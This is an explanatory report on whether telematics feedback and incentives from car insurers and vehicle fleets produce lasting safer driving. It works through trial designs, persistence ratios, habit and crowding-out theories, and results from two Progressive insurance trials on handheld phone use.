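# Does Algorithmic Feedback Change Behaviour Lastingly? Evidence from Insured Drivers, Vehicle Fleets and Coaching Programs

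## What driving feedback systems do and how lasting change is measured

Telematics uses sensors in a vehicle or phone to record how a person drives. Car insurers use the recordings to set prices, which is called usage-based insurance, and employers use them to supervise people who drive for work. Both also give drivers feedback, such as a score, a warning light, a weekly message or a comparison with other drivers. Insurers usually add an incentive, meaning money or a discount that depends on the measured behaviour.

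Insurers and road-safety researchers hope that the combination makes people drive more safely. It is harder to determine whether drivers stay safer after the feedback and the money stop, because insurers often stop recording at about the same time as the feedback ends.

### From sensor to score

Some insurers use a phone app that records driving without the customer pressing a button. *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior* describes a typical app, from the Greek company OSeven, which reads the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and GPS once a second, detects the end of the trip automatically and sends the data to the company's servers.

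A phone in a passenger's pocket records the same braking as one in the driver's, so the software next has to work out whether the phone's owner was driving. *TEXIVE* (2013) used the phone's motion as its owner got in to infer the side of the car and the row of seats. Commercial algorithms now do the job well. In *Validation of a smartphone telematics algorithm for classifying driver trips*, by Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, participants spent four weeks checking the labels on their own trips in Way to Drive, a research app that runs the same algorithms as leading insurers' apps. They found that 96.5% of the labels were correct. The app recognised 97.5% of the trips that people had driven and 91.2% of those they had not, but its accuracy on passenger trips varied a good deal from person to person.

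Small labelling errors can matter because passengers use their phones freely. If someone takes 80 trips as a driver and 20 as a passenger, all equally long, and handles the phone for 4 minutes an hour when driving and 30 as a passenger, then at those error rates about two passenger trips are recorded as drives. This raises the recorded phone use from 4 minutes an hour to about 4.6. In a randomised trial this does little harm as long as every group has the same error, but the groups may differ. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with customers of the American insurer Progressive, who could correct a trip's label in the app for up to five days. Participants who could earn money for low phone use had a reason to relabel a drive with a lot of texting as a passenger trip, so the researchers repeated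 their analysis with only the app's original labels.

The software then counts events, relying heavily on simple thresholds. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) counted a hard brake whenever the car slowed by 0.30 g or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity. This means losing about 6.6 miles per hour in one second. Rapid acceleration began at 0.27 g, and speeding at 10 miles per hour over the limit. *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* (McDonald, Rix and colleagues, 2024) used the same app with higher cut-offs of 0.40 g for braking and 0.35 g for acceleration. It ignored repeats within three seconds and counted phone handling only above 8 miles per hour.

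The choice of threshold affects the results. Adults in the first of these studies averaged 8.6 hard brakes per 100 miles before any feedback, while newly licensed teenagers in the other averaged 2.65 hard brakes and rapid accelerations combined. This difference doesn't show that teenagers brake more gently. A count of harsh events means little unless the threshold is known, so comparisons are safest within one study.

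The counts become a score. The 2025 trial, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, paid for, used scores from 0 to 100 for four behaviours. The formula belongs to the company Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which does not publish it, but participants learned roughly what a 90 required:

- under 3 minutes of handheld phone use (calling, typing or swiping with the phone in the hand) per hour of driving
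- under 3 hard brakes per 100 miles
- under 1 rapid acceleration per 100 miles
- under 15 seconds of speeding per hour of driving

The overall score was the simple average of the four scores, but these were not on comparable scales. At the start, the average participant handled a phone for 6.3% of driving time and scored about 93 for phone use, but sped for only 4.0% of driving time and scored 71 for speeding. A driver going by these scores would work on speeding rather than phone use.

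The message that follows is even simpler. One group in the AAA Foundation trial got a weekly text naming the behaviour with the lowest score and setting a target five points higher, or three points higher for phone use. After three missed weeks in a row, the text moved on to the next-lowest behaviour. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), a press release about the trial, describes the behaviour as "picked by an algorithm", which here means finding the lowest of four scores. Delgado and colleagues' weekly notifications came in three versions, depending on whether the customer's phone use was above the median for similar customers, below it, or in the best tenth.

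Machine learning is mostly used to work out what happened on a trip. It distinguishes drivers from passengers, and *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* describes OSeven using it to recognise driving behaviours as well. Newer fleet cameras add image recognition that flags a phone in the hand or eyes off the road, and some vendors have a language model write the coaching message. In the two insurance-style trials above, people set the targets and message templates in advance, so "algorithmic feedback" is an accurate term for what drivers received, while "AI feedback" fits the sensing better than the advice. Results from these fixed messages are only indirect evidence about advice that a model writes for one person.

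### Volunteers and employees

Drivers opt in to usage-based insurance. In the usual program, as Ebert and colleagues describe it, the insurer monitors the customer for a rating period of three to six months, shows scores and tips in an app, and then quotes a price for the next policy. Most customers get a discount, worth about $250 over a year on average, though very risky drivers may pay more. Some apps push feedback to the phone, but in others the customer has to look it up and can collect the discount without ever reading it.

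Fleet drivers are monitored as part of their job. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a guide from the US government's institute for occupational safety and health, describes an in-vehicle unit that records an event when the driver speeds, swerves or brakes past a preset threshold. Some units warn the driver immediately with a light or a sound. Others save video from before and after the event, and a supervisor reviews it with the driver, which the trade calls coaching. The recording need not stop after a rating period, and the person giving the feedback may also influence the driver's future at the company.

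Estimates of enrolment vary by source. JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) puts usage-based policies at 20% of all US customers, 30% of recent shoppers and 34% of people buying from a new insurer. The study drew on 12,437 people who had recently asked for a quote. Penn Medicine gives one driver in four. EMARKETER's *Telematics Insurance 2026* (2026) reports that 78% of US consumers know of telematics and 26% have enrolled. These figures come from an online survey of 2,000 people, which did not use a random sample, according to EMARKETER's *High Awareness Is Not Translating Into Telematics Program Enrollment* (2026). The 26% may include people who have since left.

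Analysts who count policies get a similar picture. Research and Markets (2026) estimates that there were 20.2 million policies in North America and 13.8 million in Europe at the end of 2024, and forecasts 31.8 million and 20.1 million for 2029. PTOLEMUS (2025), a consultancy, counts over 60 million customers in all. The market has grown, but more slowly than the industry expected. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, in *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*, quote a 2021 forecast of 60 million subscribers in the United States alone by 2023.

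Supply no longer limits the use of telematics programs. The Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed 18 insurers that together held about 90% of the state's market and found that 16 offered a program. The number of enrolled policies rose by about 45% from 2021 to 2023.

Much less data is available on fleets. SambaSafety's *2025 Telematics Report* (2025), a vendor's publication, puts the combined total for five large providers at over 5 million connections, which indicates the rough scale of use but not the share of the workforce covered.

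### What a good study needs

A customer who brakes more gently after three months with an app may have responded to the feedback, but winter may also have ended, or the customer may have changed jobs and stopped commuting at rush hour. Comparing customers with non-customers does not isolate the effect of the feedback either, because people who expect a good score are more likely to sign up, a problem researchers call selection.

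The AAA Foundation trial shows how to deal with these problems. Its researchers first used an app to record everyone's driving for six weeks without giving feedback, to get a baseline. They then randomly assigned 1,449 people to four groups. During the twelve-week intervention period, three groups received weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 for safe driving, while the app recorded the fourth, the control group, without giving feedback. In the six-week withdrawal period that followed, the feedback and the chance of a reward stopped for everyone, but the recording continued. Because the groups were assigned at random, weather, season and personality should affect all of them about equally.

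The comparison has to keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who ignored every message, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Participants in the trial opened their weekly dashboard in only 23% of weeks on average. Analyzing only those who opened it would reintroduce selection bias, because people who read about their own driving probably care about it. Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of being offered feedback rather than of reading it. Including people who didn't read the feedback dilutes the estimate, but this is the useful estimate for an insurer deciding whether to run a program.

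With enough groups, researchers can also find out which part of a program changed drivers' behaviour. Delgado and colleagues gave one group only weekly feedback comparing them with other drivers, another group only a payment of up to $50 at the end, and other groups both. Comparing the first group with the control group isolates the effect of feedback, and comparing the second with the control group isolates the effect of the incentive. The AAA Foundation trial cannot separate these effects because all three of its treated groups got feedback, tips and the chance of money.

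Neither trial can measure the observation effect, the change in driving that comes from knowing about the recording, because the control groups knew about it too. In the AAA Foundation trial's exit survey, about half of the control group agreed that the program had helped them drive more safely, although it had sent them no feedback. Some may have agreed out of politeness. If the recording did help, it helped every group, so comparing the groups cancels out its effect, and the trial would understate what the whole package does compared with having no app. To measure the observation effect, researchers need drivers who are unaware of the recorder, or an outcome such as crash claims, which insurers hold for both monitored and unmonitored customers.

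### How much of the effect remains

The persistence ratio puts a number on lasting change. It is the effect in the withdrawal period divided by the effect in the intervention period, both measured against the control group:

$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{C_w - T_w}{C_i - T_i}$$

Here *C* and *T* are the average rates of some risky behaviour in the control and treated groups, and the subscripts *i* and *w* mark the intervention and withdrawal periods. Take some invented figures for hard brakes per 100 miles:

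| | Baseline | Intervention | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Treated group | 10.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The ratio is 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5, so half of the effect lasted. Someone with data on only the treated group would see a fall from baseline of 2.5 at first and 2.0 later, and report that 80% of the improvement had lasted. The extra 30 percentage points come from whatever also made the control group drive more gently.

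The ratio averages over the whole withdrawal period, so it can be 0.5 both when the effect holds steady at half strength and when it starts at full strength and fades to nothing by the last week. It is also unreliable when the original effect was small. If feedback prevented 0.2 hard brakes per 100 miles during the intervention and 0.3 afterwards, the ratio is 1.5, most likely because of noise. The ratio is worth computing only when the original effect was clear.

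Many studies report no persistence ratio, only whether the effect was still statistically significant. By convention that means a P value below 0.05, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing. Significance is a poor substitute for the ratio because it can disappear while the difference between groups stays the same. In the AAA Foundation trial, drivers who got standard feedback averaged 73.9 on the speed score during the intervention, against 70.4 for the control group (P < 0.01). In the withdrawal period the averages were 73.6 and 70.1 (P = 0.11), so Ebert and colleagues write that the group no longer differed significantly from control. But the gap was 3.5 points in both periods, a persistence ratio of 1.0. The result for hard braking was similar. The treated group had 1.9 fewer events per 100 miles than control during the intervention and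 1.7 fewer in the withdrawal period (P = 0.060), a ratio of about 0.9.

The estimates mainly became less precise. Six weeks of driving contain fewer trips than twelve, so the averages are noisier. The researchers also corrected for making five comparisons, using a method that multiplies the smallest P value by five, the next by four, and so on, so a raw value of 0.03 can become 0.15. The effect may still have faded, because results this noisy are compatible with substantial fading as well as none. But to claim that it faded, a researcher has to show that the effects in the two periods differ, and a P value that has crossed 0.05 does not show that.

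### What exactly stopped

A persistence ratio also depends on what the researchers withdrew. Studies that report on behaviour "after the program" have switched off different combinations of feedback, incentives and monitoring.

| Study | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | Weekly comparisons, study payments | Monitoring, and an insurance discount that did not depend on phone use |
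| Ebert and colleagues, second insurance trial | Messages, leaderboards, prizes | Monitoring, and a discount that did depend on phone use |
| Ebert and colleagues, AAA Foundation trial | Weekly scores, tips, the chance of $100 | Monitoring, and $5 a week for keeping the app running |
| NIOSH fleet study | In-cab warnings, supervisors' coaching | Recording by the employer |

The most important difference is between the two insurance trials, because only in the second did customers still have money at stake after the study's rewards ended. When Delgado and colleagues stopped their messages and payments in the first trial, customers no longer had a financial reason to avoid using their phones while driving, though the app kept recording for another 40 days on average. By the second trial, Progressive had begun to count phone use in its prices, and the invitation email told customers how much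 an average person like them could save. A lasting effect in that trial is therefore good evidence that safer driving can continue without weekly messages, but weaker evidence that it can continue without a reward.

All four studies had to keep the recorder on after feedback stopped, because it was also the measuring instrument. Their ratios therefore apply to drivers who no longer received feedback but had reason to think someone could still look at their driving. By contrast, an insurance customer at the end of a rating period has a settled discount and can delete the app.

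## Theories of why changed behaviour lasts or fades

When the messages and payments stop, a driver may return to their old behaviour within the week, return to it gradually over several months, or keep driving the new way. After health programs, the return is often gradual. Wood and Neal (2016) describe a "triangular relapse pattern", in which healthy behaviour increases during a program and wanes afterwards.

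Researchers use incentives, information, habit, crowding out or changed surroundings to explain why changed behaviour lasts or fades, and several of these explanations can apply to the same driver. Rogers and Frey (2014), in *Changing Behavior Beyond the Here and Now*, point out that why a behaviour lasts often has little to do with why it began. For example, a discount may persuade a driver to put the phone away for two months, and a habit formed in those months may keep the driver doing so.

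### Incentives

In the simplest economic account, a driver weighs the pleasure of reading a text against the risk of a crash and any money at stake. Insurance weakens the incentive to drive carefully by covering part of the cost of a crash, a form of moral hazard that economists have tried to measure in insurers' records. A weekly payment for low phone use strengthens that incentive. When the payments stop, the driver faces the same choice as before the program and makes it the same way, so the effect should disappear within days, however long the program ran, and the persistence ratio should be about zero.

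In several health programs, incentives seem not to have produced lasting change. Rogers and Frey describe an eight-month weight-loss program with lottery prizes, whose participants regained all the weight within four months of its end. They also cite a review of 17 smoking studies that found no compelling evidence that competitions or incentives help people quit in the long term. One smoking program still had an effect six months after it ended, but Rogers and Frey call it an outlier.

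Body weight changes slowly, though, so people who resumed their old diet on the first day would still take months to regain the weight. The lottery result therefore can't show whether participants relapsed immediately or gradually. Hard braking and phone use would reveal a relapse immediately, which makes driving a better test of this account.

### Information and skill

Feedback may instead teach drivers facts or skills. Ebert and colleagues, explaining the design of their insurance trials, note that more than 80% of people think they are better-than-average drivers, so a comparison with others will surprise many of them. Someone who learns that most similar customers handle their phones less while driving should still know it after the messages stop. A driver who has learned to leave a bigger gap and brake earlier doesn't need a weekly score to keep doing so.

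On this account, the effect stays near full strength until the driver forgets the lesson or a change, such as a new car or a different commute, makes it out of date. The first few messages should produce most of the change in behaviour. The lesson can also do lasting harm, since a careful driver who learns how careless other people are may become less careful.

Correcting mistaken beliefs has produced lasting changes in behaviour in other fields. In one study that Rogers and Frey review, researchers corrected college students' belief that their peers approved of heavy drinking more than they themselves did, and those students drank less than a control group four to six months later. In another, boys in the Dominican Republic who were told how much schooling raises earnings completed 0.2 to 0.35 more years of school than boys who were not told. Both groups had been wrong about something they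 could not easily check. Many drivers already know that using a phone is dangerous and do it anyway, so telling them about the danger corrects less than telling them how they rank.

A message may also just remind drivers of what they already know, in which case timing is critical. Rogers and Frey cite an experiment in which a seat-belt reminder worked if drivers heard it immediately before pulling away, but not if they heard it five minutes earlier. If a warning light in the cab works only as a reminder, its effect should end when someone disconnects the light, just as the effect of a payment ends when the payment stops.

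### Habit

Psychologists define a habit as a learned link between a cue and an action. After enough repetitions in the same setting, the cue triggers the action with little or no thought. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* (Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) notes that habits are usually assumed to form in the same way whether people repeat the action for pleasure, for a reward or under coercion. If so, a habit formed while an insurer pays for the repetitions can continue after the payments stop, and more of the changed behaviour should last after a longer program ends.

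The best-known evidence comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action and do it once a day for 84 days after the same cue, such as eating fruit with lunch. Participants regularly rated how far they did it "automatically" or "without thinking". The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

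$$y = A - Be^{-cx}$$

Here *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *A* is the level at which it plateaus, *B* is the distance from the starting level to the plateau, and *c* is how fast automaticity approaches the plateau. Early repetitions add the most automaticity. The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. Missing a single day caused no lasting loss of automaticity.

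The 66-day figure has become a rule of thumb, but it describes only 39 of the 82 people with enough data, those whose ratings followed the curve closely. Any time over 84 days is an extrapolation. Later studies are few and not much stronger. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies, of which only four measured how long a habit took to form. These four reported medians of 59 to 66 days and means of 91 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one of them, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. The reviewers rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias.

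Nearly all of this evidence rests on people's ratings of their own mental states. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, a university news release, describes a study that instead used records of gym visits and of hand-washing by health workers. The hand-washing data came from badges that the workers had only just begun to wear, so any new habit began at the same time as the monitoring, which is also a problem with telematics programs.

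Ebert and colleagues cited the 66-day figure, and when their first trial produced lasting change in only a subgroup of drivers, they lengthened the program from 50 days to 70 to allow more practice. Even if the figure holds for driving, half of the drivers would need longer. It may not hold, because eating fruit with lunch happens once a day at the same table, while a phone can buzz on any road. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* supports the idea that a stable setting matters, but it too covers planned, once-a-day habits. Phone checking, which is triggered about every 12 minutes, may work differently, according to the paper's discussion section.

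Habit researchers also mostly study things people do, whereas a program to reduce phone use asks drivers not to do something. Singh and colleagues, for example, excluded studies of giving up a behaviour. A driver can practise putting the phone in a mount at the start of each trip, but it is less clear what a driver practises by ignoring it.

The feedback itself may make it harder for changed behaviour to last. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that reminders from habit apps help people repeat a behaviour but hinder them from linking it to a cue in their surroundings. The driver learns to respond to the reminders, which the program later stops sending.

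### How much a longer program should leave behind

A small model makes the habit account more precise. Let *H(t)* be the strength of a driver's habit on day *t*, from 0 for no habit to 1 for a fully automatic one:

$$H(t+1) = (1-d)\,H(t) + a\,x(t)$$

The term *x(t)* is the driver's improvement that day over what he or she would have done without the program, from 0 for none to 1 for the full effect. The gain *a* is the strength added by one day of full practice, and *d* is the share of the habit lost each day. With full practice, *H* climbs towards *a/d*. The median value of *c* in Lally and colleagues' study means that people closed about 4% of the remaining gap each day, so let *a* and *d* both be 0.04, which puts the ceiling at 1. After *n* days of full practice from a standing start, the habit is

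$$H = 1 - 0.96^{n}$$

This comes to 0.68 after a four-week program and 0.97 after twelve weeks.

Once the program stops, only the habit sustains the behaviour. Suppose that *x(t)* = *kH(t)*, where *k* is how reliably the habit wins when a text arrives and ignoring it earns nothing. The driver still gets some practice, which replaces part of the daily loss, so the habit shrinks by 4% × (1 − *k*) a day. Six weeks later, the effect as a share of its size during the program is:

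| Program | Habit at the end | Effect left if *k* = 0.5 | Effect left if *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.68 | 15% | 39% |
| 12 weeks | 0.97 | 21% | 55% |

Tripling the length of the program raises the remaining effect by about 40%, whatever the value of *k*, while raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the effect by 2.7. If *k* is 1, the habit fully renews itself and never fades. In this model, a program designer may therefore gain more by making the habit easy to keep than by adding weeks. The extra weeks matter most for people who form habits slowly. At 1% a day, the slowest speed among Lally and colleagues' 39 well-fitted participants, the habit would reach 0.25 after four weeks and 0.57 after twelve.

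The decay rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Lally and colleagues had no withdrawal period, so they measured only growth, and in this model habits must fade as fast as they form. Zhang and colleagues used an equation in which the gain shrinks as the habit gets stronger, with *a*(1 − *H(t)*)*x(t)* as the last term. They fitted it to three weeks of records from motion sensors on toothbrushes. In the first of their two studies, the best-fitting values averaged 0.20 for the gain rate *a* and 0.10 for the decay rate. At those rates, a habit comes within 5% of its plateau after nine days of full practice, so a twelve-week program leaves a habit no stronger than a four-week one does. But a simple tally of past brushing predicted the next day's brushing just as well as the equation did, so these rates may not describe habit in the psychologists' sense.

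Researchers have only very recently measured habit decay directly. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2024) followed 194 people for 91 days as they tried to break a habit of snacking, drinking, smoking or sitting. Habit strength typically fell fast and then levelled off. Among the 42 people whose decline the researchers could time best, it levelled off after a median of nine or ten days. Participants wanted to lose the habit and had made a plan to do it, so a driver's new habit should fade more slowly. But the new habit has to compete with the older one of picking up the phone, and in some participants the old habit weakened and then recovered.

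One weight-loss trial offers more direct support for long programs. In *Mechanisms of action in a behavioral weight-management program*, Bates and colleagues tested whether changes in habit strength could explain the results of a 12-week and a 52-week program. Habit explained a significant part of the effect only in the 52-week program. This finding is not conclusive, because people who are losing weight may also come to rate their habits as stronger.

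### Crowding out

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan distinguish intrinsic motivation, which comes from within a person, from extrinsic motivation such as pay. Citing them, Ebert and colleagues say that payment may work in the short term, but that people won't necessarily continue once it stops. The crowding-out account goes further and holds that payment damages the original motive. For example, a parent who used to ignore the phone for the sake of the children in the back seat starts doing it for a few dollars a week, then loses some of that restraint when the payments stop. The treated group would then drive worse than the control group, making the persistence ratio negative.

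*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation* explains that psychologists and economists use different evidence to judge whether a reward has reduced intrinsic motivation. Psychologists working in Deci and Ryan's tradition pay one group for a task, stop paying, and then let everyone choose freely whether to continue. If the group that was paid now spends less time on the task than an unpaid group, the psychologists conclude that the reward reduced intrinsic motivation. Economists count any result that contradicts ordinary price theory, such as a reward that reduces the behaviour, which can happen while the reward is still on offer. A driving trial can run the psychologists' test only if it includes a period after the reward ends.

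Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011) argue in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* that incentives sometimes work and sometimes backfire, so the task is to find out when each happens. They argue, for example, that paying a child to learn to read may teach the child to read but still make the child less likely to enjoy reading and seek it out later in life.

Attempts to repeat crowding-out results have had mixed success. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* reports an imaging experiment that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that activity in the brain's valuation areas dropped after experimenters stopped paying. *Effects of Material and Non-Material Rewards on Remembering to Do Things* replicated an earlier finding that a small reward made people worse at remembering to do something for others. With a larger reward, people remembered about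 as well as with none. That experiment tested people while the reward was on offer, so it helps show whether small payments backfire but not what happens after payments end.

Rewards generally raise performance. *Is self-determination good for your effectiveness* cites a meta-analysis of 116 studies with an average effect size of 0.34. It also cites evidence that incentives reduce intrinsic motivation and that intrinsic motivation improves performance. The paper treats these findings as only seemingly incompatible. They could all hold if people perform better while they are being paid and lose interest afterwards.

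Payment can crowd out people's own motive for driving safely only if they have one. Few drivers enjoy leaving their phone alone, so crowding out is most likely among those who already did so on principle. A trial could check whether participants who drove safely at baseline drove less safely after the payments ended.

### Changed surroundings

A single change to the car or phone can keep working after the driver has lost interest in the program. Rogers and Frey attribute such effects to a change in how much effort the later behaviour takes. In one study of retirement saving, automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 37% to 86%, and people enrolled this way keep saving from every pay cheque unless they make the effort to stop.

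For drivers, the equivalents are a setting that silences the phone while the car is moving and a dashboard phone mount. Many participants who had cut their phone use in Ebert and colleagues' first insurance trial told interviewers they had started using a mount, so the researchers gave mounts away in the second trial.

Such an effect should hold steady regardless of how long the program ran, then end abruptly when the driver changes phone or car. Drivers still need some motivation to install the mount. A mount also removes the need to hold the phone without making the phone less interesting, so a lasting fall in handheld phone use could overstate the gain in safety.

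The people around a driver can also help changed behaviour last. Friends who learn that someone never answers while driving may stop texting at that hour, which removes the temptation to pick up the phone. In *Persistence*, Frey and Rogers (2014) list external reinforcement as a separate pathway, alongside habits, changed thinking and changed future costs.

### What a withdrawal period can test

The accounts differ most in the first weeks after a program and in what they imply about its length.

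| Account | Persistence ratio | Change over the withdrawal period | Effect of a longer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | About 0 | Immediate return to the control group's level | None |
| Information and skill | Near 1 at first | Slow fade as drivers forget | Small after the first messages |
| Habit | Between 0 and 1 | Gradual fade, fastest at first | More remains, up to a plateau |
| Crowding out | Below 0 | Worse than control, perhaps with later recovery | Uncertain |
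| Changed surroundings | Near 1 | Steady until the device or setting goes | None |

Changed behaviour could fade gradually because a habit decays or because drivers forget what they learned. Zhang and colleagues used equations of the same form to model habit and how readily people remember an intended action, so the two processes can produce identical curves. Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning drivers to short and long programs, or by following drivers who change cars or routes, since knowledge should carry over to a new setting better than habit does.

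Different patterns of change can also produce the same average. If half of the drivers install a mount and keep their whole improvement while the other half revert at once, the persistence ratio is 0.5, the same as if every driver had kept half. Individual records would distinguish these cases. A ratio of zero is also ambiguous, because a new habit and crowding out may cancel each other. A trial with separate groups for feedback and payment can help separate the two effects, because crowding out predicts that drivers who received only money, but not those who received only feedback, will end up below the control group.

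A ratio near 1 is the hardest result to interpret because several explanations fit it. Drivers may remember the information, have formed a strong habit, or still use a dashboard mount. The incentive account also fits if drivers believe that the insurer may still use the recordings to set a price. Asking drivers whether they still use the mount would help test that explanation, but the incentive is hard to rule out while the recorder is still running.

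## Two insurance trials on phone use, one with a lasting effect

A University of Pennsylvania team ran two trials to reduce handheld phone use among customers of Snapshot, Progressive's usage-based insurance program. Most of the reduction disappeared after the 2019 program ended, but nearly all of the reduction from the 2021 program remained, at least for the 25 to 65 days that recording continued afterwards.

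The two programs differed in many ways, and only during the second did phone use count towards the customers' insurance price.

### Payments that worked until they stopped

In 2019, Progressive emailed 17,663 Snapshot customers, and 2,020 took part in a program that lasted about 50 days. The researchers reminded them that phone use did not affect their discount. At baseline, the median participant handled a phone for 3.6 minutes per hour of driving.

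Delgado and colleagues compared a control group with five groups that got weekly feedback, money or both. In the simplest payment scheme, drivers got a lump sum at the end of $50 if their phone use was in the lowest tenth for similar customers, $25 if it was only below the median, and otherwise nothing.

Two groups got weekly payments that drew on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Drivers in one group could earn up to $7.15 a week, or $50 in all, and those in the other could earn twice as much. Messages told both groups to expect the money every week and warned that they would lose it if they used their phones too much. Anyone who missed the full payment saw a running total of the money lost so far and was offered a fresh start.

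The table shows how much each group's handheld phone use differed from the control group's, in seconds per hour of driving. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which contain the effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Group | During the program | Afterwards | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 (−51 to 6) | +14 (−23 to 51) | −0.6 |
| Lump sum only | −18 (−46 to 10) | −1 (−36 to 34) | 0.1 |
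| Lump sum and feedback | −38 (−69 to −8) | −11 (−46 to 23) | 0.3 |
| Weekly payments up to $50 in all, and feedback | −56 (−87 to −26) | −10 (−44 to 23) | 0.2 |
| Weekly payments up to $100 in all, and feedback | −42 (−72 to −13) | −12 (−45 to 22) | 0.3 |

Phone use clearly fell in the three groups that got both feedback and money. Their average reduction was 45 seconds per hour during the program and 11 seconds afterwards, so about a quarter of the effect remained. The first two ratios in the table mean little, because neither feedback nor the lump sum had a clear effect on its own.

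None of the later differences was statistically significant, and the estimates were also smaller. In the group with weekly payments totalling up to $50, the effect fell by 46 seconds. Treating the two periods as independent gives a 95% interval for that fall of about 1 to 91 seconds. The true interval is probably narrower, since the same drivers appear in both periods. Some fading is therefore likely, although this group also had the largest initial effect, which luck may have inflated. How much of the effect remained is much less certain, because the interval for the later period includes both zero and a reduction of 28 seconds, half of the original effect.

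The trial found no sign that payment weakened drivers' own motivation. Phone use among drivers who had received only money ended up within a second of the control group's. But the margin of error was about 35 seconds either way, so the trial could easily have missed a modest increase in phone use caused by the payments.

Delgado and colleagues conclude that neither feedback alone nor a delayed payment alone changed behaviour. The estimates also fit a simpler reading, that each worked a little. Feedback cut phone use by 22 seconds and the delayed payment cut it by 18. Those add up to 40 seconds, close to the 38-second reduction from the two together. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a reduction of 72 seconds, so the trial was too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

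The evidence for framing payments as losses is also weak. Drivers with weekly payments cut their phone use by 18 seconds more than drivers who got feedback and could earn the same maximum as a lump sum, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.17 before correction for multiple comparisons). Doubling the money did not increase the effect. The weekly scheme also changed the payment timing, wording, running total and fresh starts at once, so even a clear advantage would not show that the framing caused it.

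### The drivers who changed

The quarter of participants with the heaviest phone use accounted for 63% of all handheld use, according to Ebert and colleagues' earlier report on both trials for the US Federal Highway Administration. These drivers started at 8 minutes an hour or more, and their phone use did not measurably change. If the median for similar customers was close to the participants' own 3.6 minutes, they would have had to cut their use by more than half to earn anything.

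In the next quarter, who started at between 3.6 and 8 minutes of phone use per hour, drivers offered weekly payments totalling up to $50 used their phones for 157 seconds per hour less than similar drivers in the control group, with an interval of 56 to 258. If that estimate is right, this quarter accounts for about 39 seconds of the group's average reduction of 56 seconds.

Ebert and colleagues say in the federal report that the 2019 trial produced lasting change "only for a subgroup of participants", but they don't identify the subgroup or give a figure for it. The drivers just above the median are plausible candidates because they changed most during the program.

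The remark should carry little weight, however. The researchers planned to compare each of the five programs with the control group in eight subgroups: four bands of baseline phone use, two types of phone and two levels of handheld calling. Even if no program had a lasting effect on anyone, about two of these 40 comparisons would fall below P = 0.05 by chance. Delgado and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as exploratory and underpowered, and conclude that the changes did not last.

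### A game with reachable goals

In *To get drivers to put down their phones, make it a game*, a Penn Medicine press release (Otto, 2024), Delgado compares the 2019 goals to a marathon for someone who has never run. In 2021, the researchers instead based each driver's goals on that driver's past phone use.

Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, studied 1,653 customers who had averaged at least 2 minutes of handheld phone use per hour. The program lasted ten weeks. Everyone, including the control group, got education about the risks of handheld phone use. Four other groups got progressively larger packages of interventions.

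The smallest package added only a free phone mount that clips onto an air vent. Progressive put a sticker on it that read "Driving? Park your phone here."

The next package also included a commitment and habit tips. Drivers wrote down why it would be good if everyone used their phones less at the wheel. In a survey, they then saw their own baseline phone use and chose whether to commit to cutting it by a fixed amount each week until they reached 1 minute per hour. "Yes!" was already selected, and 98.7% of those who answered agreed. For the average driver, who started at 6.4 minutes per hour, this meant a weekly cut of about half a minute per hour. Drivers also chose plans, such as entering a destination before setting off, to deal with their three biggest obstacles. Text messages later reminded them of these plans, the mount and the possible insurance discount.

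A third package turned the weekly goals into a game. Drivers started with 100 points and gained 10 for meeting a goal or lost 10 for sliding back. Those who met the goal got a harder one the next week, and those who slid back got an easier one. Platinum, the top level, required 170 points, so a driver had to meet the goal in at least seven of the ten weeks. A weekly email also ranked drivers on a leaderboard of up to ten people with similar baseline phone use. The leaderboard gave drivers who could no longer reach platinum a reason to keep trying. In WHYY's *To get people to put down their phones while driving*, Delgado explains that the game was meant to add a social incentive without necessarily adding money.

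The full package did include cash prizes. The 128 drivers who reached platinum split $2,000, or $15.63 each, and the top driver on a leaderboard earned $5 for that week. The package cost about $18 per driver, including $7 for the mount.

| Package | Handheld use during the program, against control | Afterwards | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | No clear change | No clear change | – |
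| Mount, commitment and tips | No clear change | No clear change | – |
| The above and the game | −20.5% | −16% | About 0.8 |
| The above and prizes | −27.6% | About −28% | About 1 |

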